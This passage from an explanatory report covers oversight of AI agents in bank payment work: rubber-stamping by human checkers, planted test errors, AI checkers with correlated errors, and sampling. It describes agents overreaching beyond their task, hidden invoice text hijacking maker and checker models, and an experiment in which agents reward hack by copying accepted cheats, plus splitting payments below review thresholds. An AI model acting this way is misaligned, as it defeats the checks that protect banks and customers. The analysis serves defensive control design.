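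A checker can reasonably place some trust in an agent that is right 99.8 percent of the time, but may start to treat the agent's proposal as evidence that the payment is correct. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that reviewers may stop maintaining their own understanding of the task and may eventually lose the skills to judge it. A bank might not notice this for a long time, because nothing visibly goes wrong until the agent makes a serious mistake.

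Pressure to clear the queue can make people approve actions they know they have not checked. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. One interviewee, describing a three-hour deadline, said, "I'm not going to read anything." Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 20.6 percent said they approved requests by default and 33.6 percent said they had become less careful over time. These figures are self-reported and may understate carelessness. Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or delivery pressure rather than growing trust.

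The remedy for rubber-stamping depends on its cause. A break may help a checker who has stopped noticing details, but it won't help one whose manager counts approvals per hour.

### A simulated day with 18 actions

Sending fewer approval requests might reduce fatigue. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested two ways to do this. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's bank transactions.

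One group approved or rejected every action. In the second, a language model allowed eight harmless actions and sent the other ten, including all seven overreaching ones, to the participant. The third group set rules in advance for whether the agent could always act, had to ask, or could never act in each of four categories: spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

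| Method | Participants | Average prompts per person | Overreaching requests approved when asked | Overreaching actions carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | 34 | 18.0 | 96 of 238 (40.3%) | 40.3% |
| A model screens actions first | 44 | 10.0 | 142 of 308 (46.1%) | 46.1% |
| Standing rules | 35 | 10.9 | 133 of 199 (66.8%) | 60.4% |

After statistical adjustment, participants who set standing rules blocked a smaller share of overreaching actions than those who approved each action, by 20.1 percentage points (95 percent interval 8.1 to 32.1). The rules were rarely too permissive. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved most of the overreaching actions when the agent asked. Only 15 of the 148 overreaching actions in the standing-rules group went through automatically.

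Yan's results suggest that people who get fewer requests may not examine each one more carefully. In the group with model screening, seven out of ten requests deserved a refusal, the highest share of any group, but participants still approved almost half of those seven. People with standing rules approved even more, and it is unclear why. Some may have felt that choosing "ask" had already protected them, but the study didn't test this.

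Sessions took about 11 minutes on average, so participants had little time to become tired. The study is better evidence that alert people approve actions nobody asked for, especially helpful-looking ones, than it is of fatigue. In the first group, 30 of 34 participants let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that action lowers the group's approval rate from 40 to 32 percent. In a bank, an agent might similarly request approval to pay an invoice early for a discount when the manager had asked it only to check the invoice.

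### What bank alert queues add

None of these studies tested bank staff. Bank checkers are trained and responsible for real money, which may make them more careful than volunteers, but doing the work all day for years may make them less careful.

Banks have long done a similar task, reviewing alerts about possible fraud and money laundering. *Hybrid Quantum Algorithms for Trade Surveillance Analytics* (2026) cites industry estimates that more than 95 percent of alerts about money laundering and suspicious trading are false, yet a person reviews each one. By comparison, the payment checker in the example above sees an error in only one of every 500 proposals.

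Better alert selection can reduce the time analysts waste on false alerts. *Detection, Attribution, Narration (2026)* describes a month in which three analysts used a new system to find money mules, people whose accounts are used to move stolen money. The share of alerts that led to a real finding rose from 61 to more than 89 percent, while monthly alerts rose from 211 to 302. False alerts fell from about 82 to 33 or fewer. The analysts said that summaries from a language model made the work less demanding, but the trial's figures do not show whether they missed fewer suspicious accounts.

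It is harder to establish how much a bank analyst's scrutiny declines during a shift. *PixSim (2026)*, a simulator of fraud in instant payments, assumes a median review time of six minutes because its developers had no public source for the figure. They also assumed that analysts catch 50 to 85 percent of fraud, depending on the type. For security monitoring, the survey of alert screening cites analysts' perceptions and practitioners' reports as evidence that decisions get worse. A bank that wants to know its checkers' catch rate will probably have to measure it.

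### Sending fewer and better-chosen requests

Suppose the bank uses its tiers to send only 200 of the 2,000 daily proposals to a checker, and those 200 contain three of the four errors. The checkers now see about 66 sound proposals for each bad one. Two checkers splitting the work could spend two minutes on each proposal and finish in less than three and a half hours.

If reviewers catch 70 percent of the three errors in the smaller queue, they stop an average of 2.1 errors a day. If they spent their full 12 hours on all 2,000 payments instead, they would have about 22 seconds for each and would need to catch more than about half of the four errors to do better. The smaller queue leaves the fourth error unreviewed, so the bank still needs limits on the payments it does not check.

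The evidence for this remedy is mixed. The money-mule trial shows that better selection can reduce false alerts, but Yan's participants did not become stricter when they had fewer prompts. Hyrax reports that users of Anthropic's coding agent reject 39 percent of its overall plans but approve almost every individual prompt. Users may read plans more carefully, but plans may also contain more to disagree with.

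If even the smaller queue keeps growing, the bank should slow the agent down or add checkers. Managers should not reward checkers for how many actions they approve per hour.

### Planting test errors

A bank can measure the catch rate by adding fake payments with known errors to the queue. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend planting known errors in an agent's output, and using missed ones to trigger a break, rotation or retraining. For payments, it could work like this:

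1. A small team outside the checking department copies a past error, such as an invoice with a recently changed account number.
2. The gate marks the payment as a test, but the checker cannot see the mark.
3. If the checker rejects it, the gate records a catch. If the checker approves it, the gate records a miss and blocks release.
4. The gate then tells the checker that it was a test and what was wrong.

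The fake payee's account should belong to the bank, so that if the block fails, the money only moves between the bank's own accounts. The bank also has to keep tests out of its ledger and payment totals.

Four tests a day would take checkers about eight minutes and give 100 results in 25 working days. If the checkers caught 70, the true catch rate would probably be between 60 and 79 percent. If each of two checkers got half the tests and caught 35 of 50, the range for each would be 55 to 82 percent, which is too wide to rank them by small differences. The tests also make errors more common. With three real errors and four fake ones among 204 proposals, about one in 29 would be wrong.

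The bank can use the test result in its rule for deciding which payments to review. With a 70 percent catch rate, reviewing a wire was worth the cost if the wire was above about $1,430. If tests showed a catch rate of only 14 percent, about the same as in Anthropic's study, the threshold would rise to about $7,100. The bank should try to improve the checking first, but until it succeeded, reviewing $5,000 wires would cost more than it saved.

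Mitchell and colleagues propose planting errors but do not test the method. Planted errors can clearly measure whether checkers catch similar errors. It is less certain whether they also make checkers more careful with real payments.

### Rotation and proof of checking

Rotation moves checkers to other work before their attention fades. Mitchell et al. and Yu et al. both recommend it, but neither paper tests it. Anthropic's study suggests a possible limit of 50 requests, but the published figures do not show whether a break restores attention. A bank could test this by comparing the share of planted errors that checkers catch before and after breaks. Frequent rotation also has a drawback, because a checker who has handled the same suppliers for years may notice an unusual invoice that a newcomer would approve.

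The bank can also require evidence that the checker looked at the documents. Having the checker type the amount from the invoice before the screen shows the payment amount is better than requiring a click on the invoice, because someone can open an invoice and close it without reading it. At Citigroup, typing $280 from the original instruction would have triggered a mismatch with $81 trillion. If typing the amount takes 15 seconds per payment, it adds 50 minutes a day for 200 payments. The earlier screen experiments support giving people the evidence, but they did not test making them type it in.

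### Signs of rubber-stamping

A high approval rate is weak evidence of rubber-stamping. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, but notes that most prompts are probably for safe commands. A perfect checker would approve 99.8 percent of the 2,000 proposals.

Yu and colleagues suggest investigating long runs of approvals. In the full queue, a checker who caught 70 percent of errors and never rejected a sound payment would have about a 37 percent chance of approving 700 in a row. In the smaller queue, where errors are more common, the same checker would have only about a 1.5 percent chance of approving 400 in a row, so a run of that length would justify a closer look.

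Other records are more informative:

- The checker approves payments faster than anyone could read them.
- A $50,000 wire to a new payee takes no longer than a routine payment.
- The checker stops opening documents, even for unusual payments.
- Approvals bunch together just before a payment deadline.

The bank should measure how long the checker had the payment open on screen, not how long the payment waited for approval. In the study by Yu and colleagues, the median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because the changes spent longer in a queue, while reviewers wrote fewer comments.

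Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to improve their score. Each remedy creates opportunities for gaming:

| Remedy | How people could game it | How to make that harder |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer requests | A manager raises the review threshold until the queue fits the available staff | Risk management sets the threshold |
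| Planted errors | Checkers learn to recognize the fakes or warn each other | Copy real errors and give each checker different ones |
| Rotation | A dishonest maker waits for a careless checker's turn | Assign payments at random among several checkers |
| Typing in the amount | A colleague reads out the amount from the agent's note | Ask for a different detail each time |
| Monitoring time and approvals | Checkers leave payments open, or reject a few sound ones | Compare the records with catch rates on planted errors |

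## Whether an AI system can be the checker

Software does not tire, so a bank whose agent prepares 3,000 payments a day could have an AI system check them all instead of asking people to. The bank would first have to decide whether that system counts as a second party. A valid checker has to supply four things:

- A separate judgement: the checker reaches its own conclusion, and whatever misled the maker does not automatically mislead the checker too.
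- Separate access: the checker has its own login and gets documents from the bank's records, not from the maker.
- Authority to refuse: a rejection stops the payment, and the maker cannot override it.
- Someone answerable: a named person has to explain a wrong approval and face the consequences.

In its June draft, the FSB similarly asks that human overseers have "sufficient ability, authority, and incentive to intervene". Fixed rules, a second language model and a person meet the four requirements to different degrees.

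| Requirement | Fixed rules | Second language model | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate judgement | Yes, but only on questions that someone has turned into a rule | Partly, because it may share the maker's errors | Yes, if the person studies the evidence |
| Separate access | Yes, if the rules read the bank's records directly | Yes, if it fetches its own documents | Yes, if the person opens the originals |
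| Authority to refuse | Yes, if the approval gate enforces it | Yes, if the approval gate enforces it | Yes, if the person can refuse a senior colleague |
| Someone answerable | The owner of the rules | An owner who probably never saw the payment | The checker |

A rule can compare an invoice with a purchase order, but checking whether a supplier's email explains a higher price requires reading the email, which a language model can do. An impatient director also can't pressure the model by threatening its career, as they could with an employee, but a director who can edit its instructions could change what it approves.

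### The case for a machine checker

*Agentic AI in Banking* (Banerjee, 2025) argues that human checking slows banks down and that one AI system should do both the maker's and the checker's work, with people handling exceptions and reviewing samples afterwards. Banerjee is an executive at WNS, which sells process services to banks and so has a commercial interest in the change. The article promises 70 to 80 percent less processing time and half as many errors, but names no bank or study as the source of either figure.

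Having one AI system both prepare and approve payments would abolish maker-checker, since a single fault could cause it to prepare a wrong payment and then approve it. A separate AI checker is easier to defend because it can compare every line of an invoice with the contract, the purchase order and two years of earlier payments, while a person with only a few seconds per payment can read little more than the payee and the amount.

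Machine review is also cheap, so even a mediocre machine checker is worth adding where nobody checks payments. If a machine review costs five cents and catches only 40 percent of wrong payments, it pays for itself on any wire above about $31, using the earlier error and recovery rates for wires. The threshold was about $1,430 for a person who costs $4 per review and catches 70 percent.

There is some evidence that a model can catch violations by agents that run on the same model. In an experiment in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), an AI reviewer read 172 pieces of code that broke an explicit rule and approved only one. But anyone who compared the code with the rule could see the violation. An agent's misreading of an invoice is harder to catch, because a checker that runs on the same model may misread the invoice in the same way.

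### What happens when both models fail together

Suppose an agent gets 1 percent of payments wrong and the checker misses 10 percent of errors. If the agent's mistakes are no harder for the checker to spot than any others, the share of payments that are wrong and still get through is

0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001, or 0.1 percent

At 3,000 payments a day, 30 are wrong and three get through. Now suppose the two models tend to fail on the same invoices, so the checker misses 60 percent of this particular maker's errors:

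0.01 × 0.60 = 0.006, or 0.6 percent

That is 18 wrong payments a day instead of three. A vendor's general test might still show the checker missing only 10 percent of errors, so the bank would not learn about the problem from that test.

It takes surprisingly little correlation to produce this result. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the standard formula for two models that judge the same question:

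share both get wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and ρ is the correlation between the errors, which is zero if they are independent. If the maker is wrong about 1 percent of payments and the checker about 10 percent, the formula gives 0.001 + 0.030ρ. A correlation of about 0.17 raises the result to 0.006, or 0.6 percent of payments. Because the maker is wrong about only 1 percent of payments, these shared errors make up most of the maker's errors.

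### How often different models make the same mistake

Different language models make the same mistakes much more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had picked randomly among the three wrong answers. In a second set, with 349 models, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance.

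Buying the two models from different companies helps only a little. After adjusting for accuracy, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about two percentage points more often than models from different companies in the first set, and about seven points more often in the second. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even across companies. Better models make fewer mistakes, but their remaining mistakes may be harder for another good model to catch.

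Adding more models does not solve this either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and used the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391. Kohli converted this into a number of independent votes:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

With that correlation, a panel of any number of models is worth at most about 2.6 independent votes. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, whereas nine independent judges with the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong. The same calculation for human annotators gave between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset. People share errors too, as Citibank's three approvers did, but apparently less than these models do.

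*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. At least one of the 15 models tested was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent.

Confidence scores may not reveal these shared errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models were often highly confident in the wrong answers they shared, and that all four models tested got six of 46 questions wrong. The sample is too small for a reliable rate.

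Gorbett and colleagues, two of whom work at the US bank Capital One, tested whether mixing model families reduces shared errors. They had 15 models judge true and false claims, and trained simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and with a second type of classifier it rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. Each model's accuracy mattered more than its family, so a bank choosing a checker should prioritize accuracy over using a different model family.

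None of these studies used payments, and many of the models are older than those a bank would buy today. The models' error rates were also far above 1 percent, so a bank can't put the studies' correlations directly into the calculation above. The studies give good reason not to assume that errors are independent, but they are weak evidence for any particular miss rate.

### Measuring the overlap in a bank

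A bank can better estimate the machine checker's miss rate from its own records. It can use supplier complaints and reconciliation to find payments the agent got wrong, then run the checker on them. Out of 50 such payments, a checker with a 10 percent miss rate would miss about five, and one with a 60 percent miss rate would miss about 30. Errors that staff invent for a test are less useful because the agent might never make them.

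Gorbett and colleagues also describe a test that works when nobody knows the right answers. The bank gives each model two opposite statements, such as "every branch confirmed the work" and "at least one branch did not". If both models accept both statements, they must have shared an error. The test gives only a minimum for shared errors, because it can't distinguish two models that accept the false statement and reject the true one from two models that are right.

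### A model that grades its own relatives

A model may also overrate work that resembles its own. Kim and colleagues tested this by using one model's answers as the key for scoring the others. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the judge, especially those from the same company as the judge, and lowered the scores of more accurate models.

An AI judge marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given that answer itself. This is a reason for a bank not to save money by using a small model to check a better one. The small model would approve the errors both models make and reject some payments that only the better model got right.

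Kim's test measures shared answers but not bias toward familiar prose. Earlier work by Panickssery and colleagues (2024), which both Kim and Gorbett cite, found that model judges rate text they generated themselves more highly than other text. This bias could affect a checker that reads the maker's note, especially if both run on the same model.

### Shared documents and persuasive notes

Two models with unrelated errors can still fail together if they read the same false document. A forged invoice misleads both, and hidden text that hijacks the maker may also hijack the checker. The checker can use the bank's own records. It can also read the invoice as an image, which removes white text on a white page, but a fraudster may hide instructions another way.

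The maker's note can also mislead the checker. Vaid cites earlier research in which models tended to agree with users' views, and a checker that reads "the branch manager has confirmed this" may accept the sentence as proof. The simplest precaution is to withhold the note. The checker works out the payee, amount and date from the documents without seeing the proposal, and ordinary software compares the results with the proposal. The note then can't influence the checker, but both models may still misread the same invoice.

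However it is designed, an AI checker faces no personal consequences for approving a bad payment. The bank can name an owner who answers for the checker's instructions, its test results and the decision to use it, but that person did not assess the $48,000 payment that went wrong. If the same person also controls the maker, the bank loses its protection against collusion too.

### When agents copy an accepted shortcut

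A checker's decisions can also influence what makers do next. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so that code could pass it only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. Exploiting a flaw in the marking to pass is called reward hacking. The agents could open a shared record of their teammates' earlier submissions, and software labelled each one "accepted" if it passed the visible tests.

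Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work in the record. Rejecting the cheat only partly deterred other agents. In the experiment where the AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record still cheated.

An agent might split an invoice into two payments that each fall below the review threshold. If the checker accepts this and other agents can read the history of accepted payments, they could copy the practice. An approval gate would still stop the split payments that the checker recognized, but the checker would have to recognize many more of them.

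The results varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the 17 experiments, and every task was a programming problem, so the rates for payments may be quite different.

The experiments suggest that a bank could take the simple precaution of starting a new session for each payment and keeping other agents' submissions out of the maker's view. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in the same conversation 70 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for agents that had first seen an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 percent.

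### What supervisors accept

In its June draft, the FSB expects that firms may need "AI-in-the-loop" monitoring as they use more AI. In this arrangement, AI tracks performance and raises alerts while people stay in control. The FSB adds that agents may sometimes need monitoring that is continuous or "performed by AI", but that firms and individuals remain accountable. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* explains the concern, which is that an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps and go wrong at any of them.

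According to The Asian Banker, the International Organization of Securities Commissions reported in May 2026 that some of its member supervisors were experimenting with AI that assesses other AI systems, which it calls "AI as a judge".

Monitoring is a weaker role than approval. A monitor alerts someone to an unusual pattern, perhaps after the money has left, whereas a checker must approve a transaction before the money can leave. The draft's section on human oversight does not specify whether both parties to a dual authorisation must be people. A bank could interpret this as allowing an AI checker, but the draft is voluntary and does not explicitly permit one.

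Singapore's SAFR and the OCC's framework both allow for some actions to be released without a person's approval, but that does not mean they accept a language model as the second approver. Where a contract or the bank's own policy requires two parties, the bank should ask its supervisor before it counts a model as one of them.

### Letting AI screen and a person decide

A bank can get most of the benefit of a machine checker without making it the only checker, but much depends on how the machine and human checks are arranged. The table assumes 3,000 payments a day, 30 of them wrong, and a person who catches 70 percent of the wrong payments they see, independently of the machine.

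| Arrangement | Wrong payments released if the machine misses 10% | If it misses 60% |
|---|---|---|
| A person checks everything | 9 | 9 |
| The machine approves or rejects alone | 3 | 18 |
| The machine clears most payments and refers the rest to a person | 11 | 22 |
| The machine can reject, and a person checks everything it passes | 1 | 5 |

The third arrangement lets through more errors than the machine alone, because the person sometimes overrules a correct warning. Its advantage is that the person can approve sound payments that the machine wrongly flags. If the machine wrongly flags 2 percent of sound payments, people would review fewer than 90 payments a day. They would probably also catch more than 70 percent of the errors if each warning came with its evidence. But nobody reviews the errors the machine clears, so better human checking cannot catch them.

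The last arrangement is the safest, but it would need 25 checkers to cover all 3,000 payments. A bank can use it for payments above its review threshold and have the machine screen the smaller ones, which nobody would otherwise check before release. Replacing the person altogether would cost more than it saves on large payments. On a $50,000 wire, at the error and recovery rates used earlier, a machine that misses 60 percent of errors would save the $4 cost of review but add $60 to the expected loss.

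The person must check as carefully as if no machine had already looked. If the machine catches 40 percent of errors and the person's catch rate on the rest falls from 70 to 50 percent, together they catch 70 percent, the same as the person alone. This is a realistic worry, since Yan's participants still approved almost half of the overreaching actions after a model had screened out the harmless ones.

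People can also approve the rule instead of each payment. The Asian Banker describes a large bank where an agent proposes new rules for detecting fraud, and a member of the fraud team must approve each rule before it takes effect. The bank's systems monitor more than 80 million signals a day, far too many for people to review, but a person can spend an hour studying a proposed rule because it needs approval only once. The agent has helped to write or update three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules, and the bank says it contributed to a fall of more than 20 percent in fraud losses.

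Screening may also erode checkers' skills. According to DIGIT, the FSB's final report lists skill erosion as a risk of AI. A bank can limit it by regularly giving its checkers some payments that the machine has not screened and comparing their decisions with the machine's.

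## Approving before execution or sampling afterwards

A bank that lets software release most of an agent's actions still has to find out how many of them were wrong. One way is to have people review a sample of the completed actions. A reviewer might read the same documents as a checker would, but too late to stop the action.

Prior approval can stop a wrong action before it does harm, but it delays every action and takes a lot of reviewers' attention. *Another potential AI problem* (Crosman, 2026) reports that bank leaders already worry that staff miss mistakes by AI that is usually right. Sampling afterwards causes no delay, but a reviewer who finds a wrong refund is too late to prevent it. The reviewer can still work out why the agent made it and stop the agent from making more.

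Approving every action also costs far more than sampling. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, 0.1 percent of them wrong, and each review takes three minutes. Approving every action would take 500 hours a day and cost $40,000 at $80 an hour. If checkers catch 70 percent of errors, they would stop seven of the ten wrong actions at about $5,700 per error stopped, which is far too much for fee refunds. Reviewing a sample of 200 afterwards would take ten hours and cost $800.

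### How long a sample takes to find an error

If each action has a chance p of being wrong, a random sample of n actions contains no errors with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that it contains at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

For a daily sample of 200 and an error rate of 0.1 percent, this is

1 − 0.999^200 = 0.18

The bank has about an 18 percent chance each day of finding at least one error in its sample. On average, it finds the first after about five and a half days (1 / 0.18), by which time the agent has taken some 55 wrong actions. There is a 6 percent chance that the bank finds none in two weeks.

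This assumes that the reviewer recognizes every error in the sample. If the reviewer catches only 70 percent of them, the daily chance of discovering an error falls to 13 percent, and the agent takes about 77 wrong actions before the first discovery. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident but missed hidden defects because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence about the particular task. Mitchell and colleagues argue that reviewing outputs alone does not reliably catch agents' errors. The reviewer should therefore also read the log of the agent's steps and the original invoice for each sampled payment.

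A larger sample helps, but reviewing it soon takes a lot of staff time. *Number of Samples Required to Detect Violations with Predefined Probabilities* (2020), a table from the US food inspection agency FSIS, lists 2,995 samples for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one violation when the violation rate is 0.1 percent. Reviewing that many actions a day, at three minutes each, would take about 150 hours.

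A sample with no errors is also weaker evidence than it looks. *Confidence Probability versus Detection Probability* distinguishes the chance of detecting a problem, which an auditor calculates before sampling, from the confidence the auditor can state after finding none. After checking 200 actions and finding no errors, the bank can be 95 percent confident only that the error rate is below about 1.5 percent, which could still mean 150 wrong actions out of 10,000 a day. Lowering that limit to 0.1 percent would take 15 consecutive days of checking 200 actions and finding no errors.

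Sampling is much better at catching a fault that causes many errors at once. Ten errors a day add up to 300 in a month. If all 300 happened on one day, 3 percent of that day's actions would be wrong, and a sample of 200 would have a 99.8 percent chance of including at least one error.

### Choosing which actions to review

The bank can find errors sooner by choosing part of the sample deliberately. Software outside the agent should make the selection, and the agent should not know which actions a person will review. A daily sample of 200 might look like this:

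| Basis for selection | Actions | How the software chooses them |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 100 | Every action has the same chance |
| Risk | 40 | Large amounts or serious effects on customers |
| Novelty | 30 | New payees, invoice layouts or types of request |
| Uncertainty | 30 | The agent or a separate model expressed doubt |

If the 100 targeted actions are ten times as likely to be wrong as the average action, the chance of finding an error on a given day rises from 18 percent to about 67 percent. Reviewers then find their first error after a day and a half on average, by which time the agent has taken about 15 wrong actions instead of 55.

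*Counting Under Disagreement* (2026) sets the chance of reviewing an item in proportion to the money at stake times the typical size of the model's error, in order to estimate a dollar total as precisely as possible. A $4,000 refund is then ten times as likely to be sampled as a $400 refund with the same chance of error. A refund with a 10 percent chance of error is only about three times as likely to be sampled as one of the same amount with a 1 percent chance, because the typical error grows with the square root of p(1 − p), where p is the chance of error. The paper also counts all the records that share a text, so a refund template that the agent uses thousands of times is worth reviewing even if the agent seems only slightly unsure about it.

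Some evidence for selecting cases for review by novelty comes from network security. *PairAudit* (2026) directed a fixed number of reviews toward unfamiliar types of attack. Reviewers corrected about 1,890 errors instead of 1,100 in one dataset, and about 460 instead of 380 in another. In all four main scenarios, the gain on unfamiliar attacks was larger than the overall gain, so reviewers must have caught fewer errors on familiar ones. A bank that reviewed only unusual payments could likewise miss a routine error.

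An agent's expressed uncertainty is useful only if the agent tends to be less certain when it is wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2 percent of one system's work but 29.6 percent of the other's, so accuracy alone is a poor guide to how much review an agent needs.

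Uncertainty is least useful when the agent is confidently wrong, for example because hidden text in an invoice has misled it. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) shows that sampling by a model's uncertainty can give a less precise estimate than uniform random sampling if the model badly underestimates its error. Because half of the sample is random, these confident errors can still be selected.

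The random half is also the simplest basis for estimating the error rate. In the example above, the full sample would contain about 1.1 errors a day, a rate of 0.55 percent, more than five times the true rate. The OCC's *Sampling Methodologies* (2020), a handbook for bank examiners, says that examiners can use their judgment to target likely problems but cannot extrapolate the results to all transactions. If a bank knows how likely each action was to be selected, it can correct for the differences by giving more weight to errors in actions it was less likely to review.

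Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, combine these ideas into a procedure:

1. A person reviews every decision whose confidence score is below a threshold.
2. The software also picks a small random share of the remaining decisions for review, say 2 percent.
3. An error found in that random share counts 50 times, because each such decision had a one-in-50 chance of review.
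4. The software raises the threshold when too many errors seem to be escaping review, and lowers it when reviewers are finding more than they need to.

The procedure keeps the share of errors that go unreviewed close to a target, even if the confidence scores are poor. The gap is at most (1/η + 1/γ) / N, where η is the size of the threshold adjustments, γ is the random share and N is the expected number of errors. With a random share of 2 percent and ten errors a day, the 1/γ term alone allows a gap of 17 percentage points after 30 days (50 / 300). Gibbs and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is weak when errors are rare, and they offer a version that instead limits unreviewed errors as a share of all decisions, which suits an accurate agent better.

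The tests of the procedure covered safety screening, text annotation and data labeling, not payments. In the two safety datasets, 21 and 30 percent of the cases were errors. The procedure also assumes that the reviewer is always right. A bank can relax that assumption by planting errors here too, as *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proposes. If reviewers catch 70 percent of the planted errors and find seven real errors in the random half, that half probably contains about ten.

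### What to do after finding an error

Suppose a reviewer finds that an agent refused to refund a fee because it misread the rule for joint accounts. The bank should then take several steps:

1. Refund the customer and correct the record.
2. Use the agent's log to find the cause.
3. Search all earlier decisions for the same cause, not just those in the sample.
4. Move fee decisions on joint accounts to a tier that needs human approval.
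5. Fix the agent and draw a new random sample from joint accounts before restoring the old tier.

The search for similar cases matters most to customers, because a 2 percent sample will have missed most of those cases. The OCC handbook tells examiners to look for root causes, and to consider both whether apparently isolated errors share one and whether a bank should review past cases when customers may have been harmed. It leaves the bank to work out how far a problem extends.

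The handbook's example of loans from three channels shows why the new sample should be narrower. Examiners find no errors in 26 loans from two channels but two errors in the five loans from the third. Five loans are too few for a reliable error rate, so the examiners may draw a new sample from that channel alone.

The true error rate can be much higher than the rate in a sample, even when the sample contains only a few errors. Two violations in a sample of 230 loans is a rate of 0.87 percent, but the upper limit in the OCC's tables is 2.3 percent at 90 percent confidence. For an agent that takes 10,000 actions a day, those rates would mean 87 and 230 wrong actions a day.

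### Delaying execution so that someone can stop it

A bank can also hold actions for a set time and let people stop them, which is a middle option between approving each action and reviewing it later. In the simplest version, the action goes ahead unless someone objects, as with the cooling-off period for a supplier's new account number. This works poorly if nobody has a reason to look, as with the overnight instant payment of $9,000.

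A stronger version combines the delay with sampling. The approval gate holds all of the day's actions until reviewers have checked 200 of them. If they find a serious error, the gate holds the whole batch until staff have searched it for similar cases. The table assumes 10,000 actions, reviewers who catch 70 percent of errors, and a search that finds every action affected by a fault.

| Control | Review time | Stopped if ten unrelated actions are wrong | Stopped if one fault spoils 300 |
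|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | 500 hours | 7 | 210 or more |
| Sample 200 afterwards | 10 hours | 0 | 0 |
| Hold the batch and sample 200 | 10 hours, plus any search | 0.14 | About 296 |

Holding the batch stops only about one unrelated error a week, so it can't replace approval of large wires. But it protects against a shared fault better than individual approval does, and takes a fiftieth of the review time. Because agents' errors can be clustered, holding the batch is a good option for large numbers of small payments that can wait until the end of the day.

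A shorter delay requires more sampling for the same protection. If the bank split the day into five batches and sampled 40 actions from each, the chance of noticing a fault that affected 3 percent of a batch would fall from 99 to 57 percent. To keep the chance at 99 percent, the bank would have to sample 200 actions from each batch, or 1,000 a day, because the sample size needed hardly depends on the size of the batch when the batch is large.

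### Which workflows suit which control

| Workflow | Main control | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Case notes | Sample afterwards | Staff can usually correct a note before anyone relies on it |
| Fee refunds | Sample afterwards, with a daily cap | The amounts are small and mostly recoverable |
| Closing fraud or money laundering alerts | Sample afterwards; approve first for high-risk customers | Staff can reopen an alert, but the money may have moved |
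| Account freezes | Short automatic hold, then human approval | A late freeze and a wrongful one can both do serious harm |
| Small outgoing payments | Hold the batch and sample it | One fault can affect many payments |
| Outgoing payments above the review threshold | Approve each one | The bank may not get the money back |

A workflow can need different controls for different cases. For example, a case note that recommends closing a customer's account should require approval before another agent acts on it.

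The risk of closing alerts is easy to misjudge because mistakes rarely come to light by themselves. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* attributes some of agents' success in software to how quickly errors surface there. Refund errors may also surface because customers complain, but a money launderer will not report that the bank wrongly closed an alert. The bank therefore needs to review a larger sample of closed alerts than the limited immediate harm might suggest.

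Banks already sample closed money laundering alerts to check whether analysts followed policy. Berkovic writes in *AML Quality Assurance*, a vendor article, that no regulator publishes a benchmark error rate or minimum sample size, so each bank has to justify its own. Berkovic also describes a $125 million US penalty against UBS Financial Services in August 2026, in a case where a gap in report generation led to about two years of missed alerts. A sample of closed alerts cannot reveal alerts the system never created. For the same reason, a bank should sample an agent's payments from the ledger, not from the agent's own list.

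### From approving every item to reviewing exceptions

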